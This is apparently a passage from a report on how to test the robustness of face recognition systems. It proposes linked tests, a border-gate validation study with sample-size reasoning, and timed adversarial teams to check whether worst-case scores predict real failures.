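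Linked tests seem the better choice for semantic robustness too. They would share the attributes, units and threshold, and as many of the people as possible. The purpose would determine which score comes first. For a border gate, it would be the score on real and edited photographs, and for a bank that accepts uploaded pictures, it would be the score from the search. According to DIN, ISO/IEC 19795-1 already has a clause on reporting performance across factors, and the part on ordinary changes could be added there.

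### Comparing the tests with failures in real use

Nobody seems to have shown which of these tests predicts failures outside the laboratory. The high correlations that Zhang and Sun report for RobFace are with their own search, not with a system in use.

A validation study would run the same models on every test and then in real use. Border gates are a good place to start because an officer checks each traveller the gate rejects, so researchers can tell which rejections were wrong. With the travellers' consent, researchers could store the gate and passport photographs from 200,000 crossings, record glasses, pose and the time between the two photographs for each, and run all the models on them. If 15% of travellers had new glasses and a model failed to match 3% of those travellers, it would make 900 errors, enough to estimate its error rate reliably.

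The study would need many models. With ten models, a correlation of 0.6 between test scores and real failures would have a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.9. With 30, the interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.8.

Each test should also have to predict real failures better than accuracy on unedited photographs does. For example, it might predict which of two models that are equally accurate on those photographs will fail to recognise more travellers when they put on glasses.

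Gate records don't show when a gate has accepted an impostor, so researchers would have to measure false matches by comparing the stored photographs with other people's passport photos. Even with 200,000 crossings, very rare combinations of changes would remain largely untested.

Worst-case scores need a different comparison. The researchers could hire several teams, give each the same time and the same limits on editing, and ask them to defeat every model. If models with higher robust accuracy took longer to defeat, the standard should include the search. Otherwise, the search would be measuring how well one algorithm finds edits in one generator, and the standard should leave it out until someone builds a better search.
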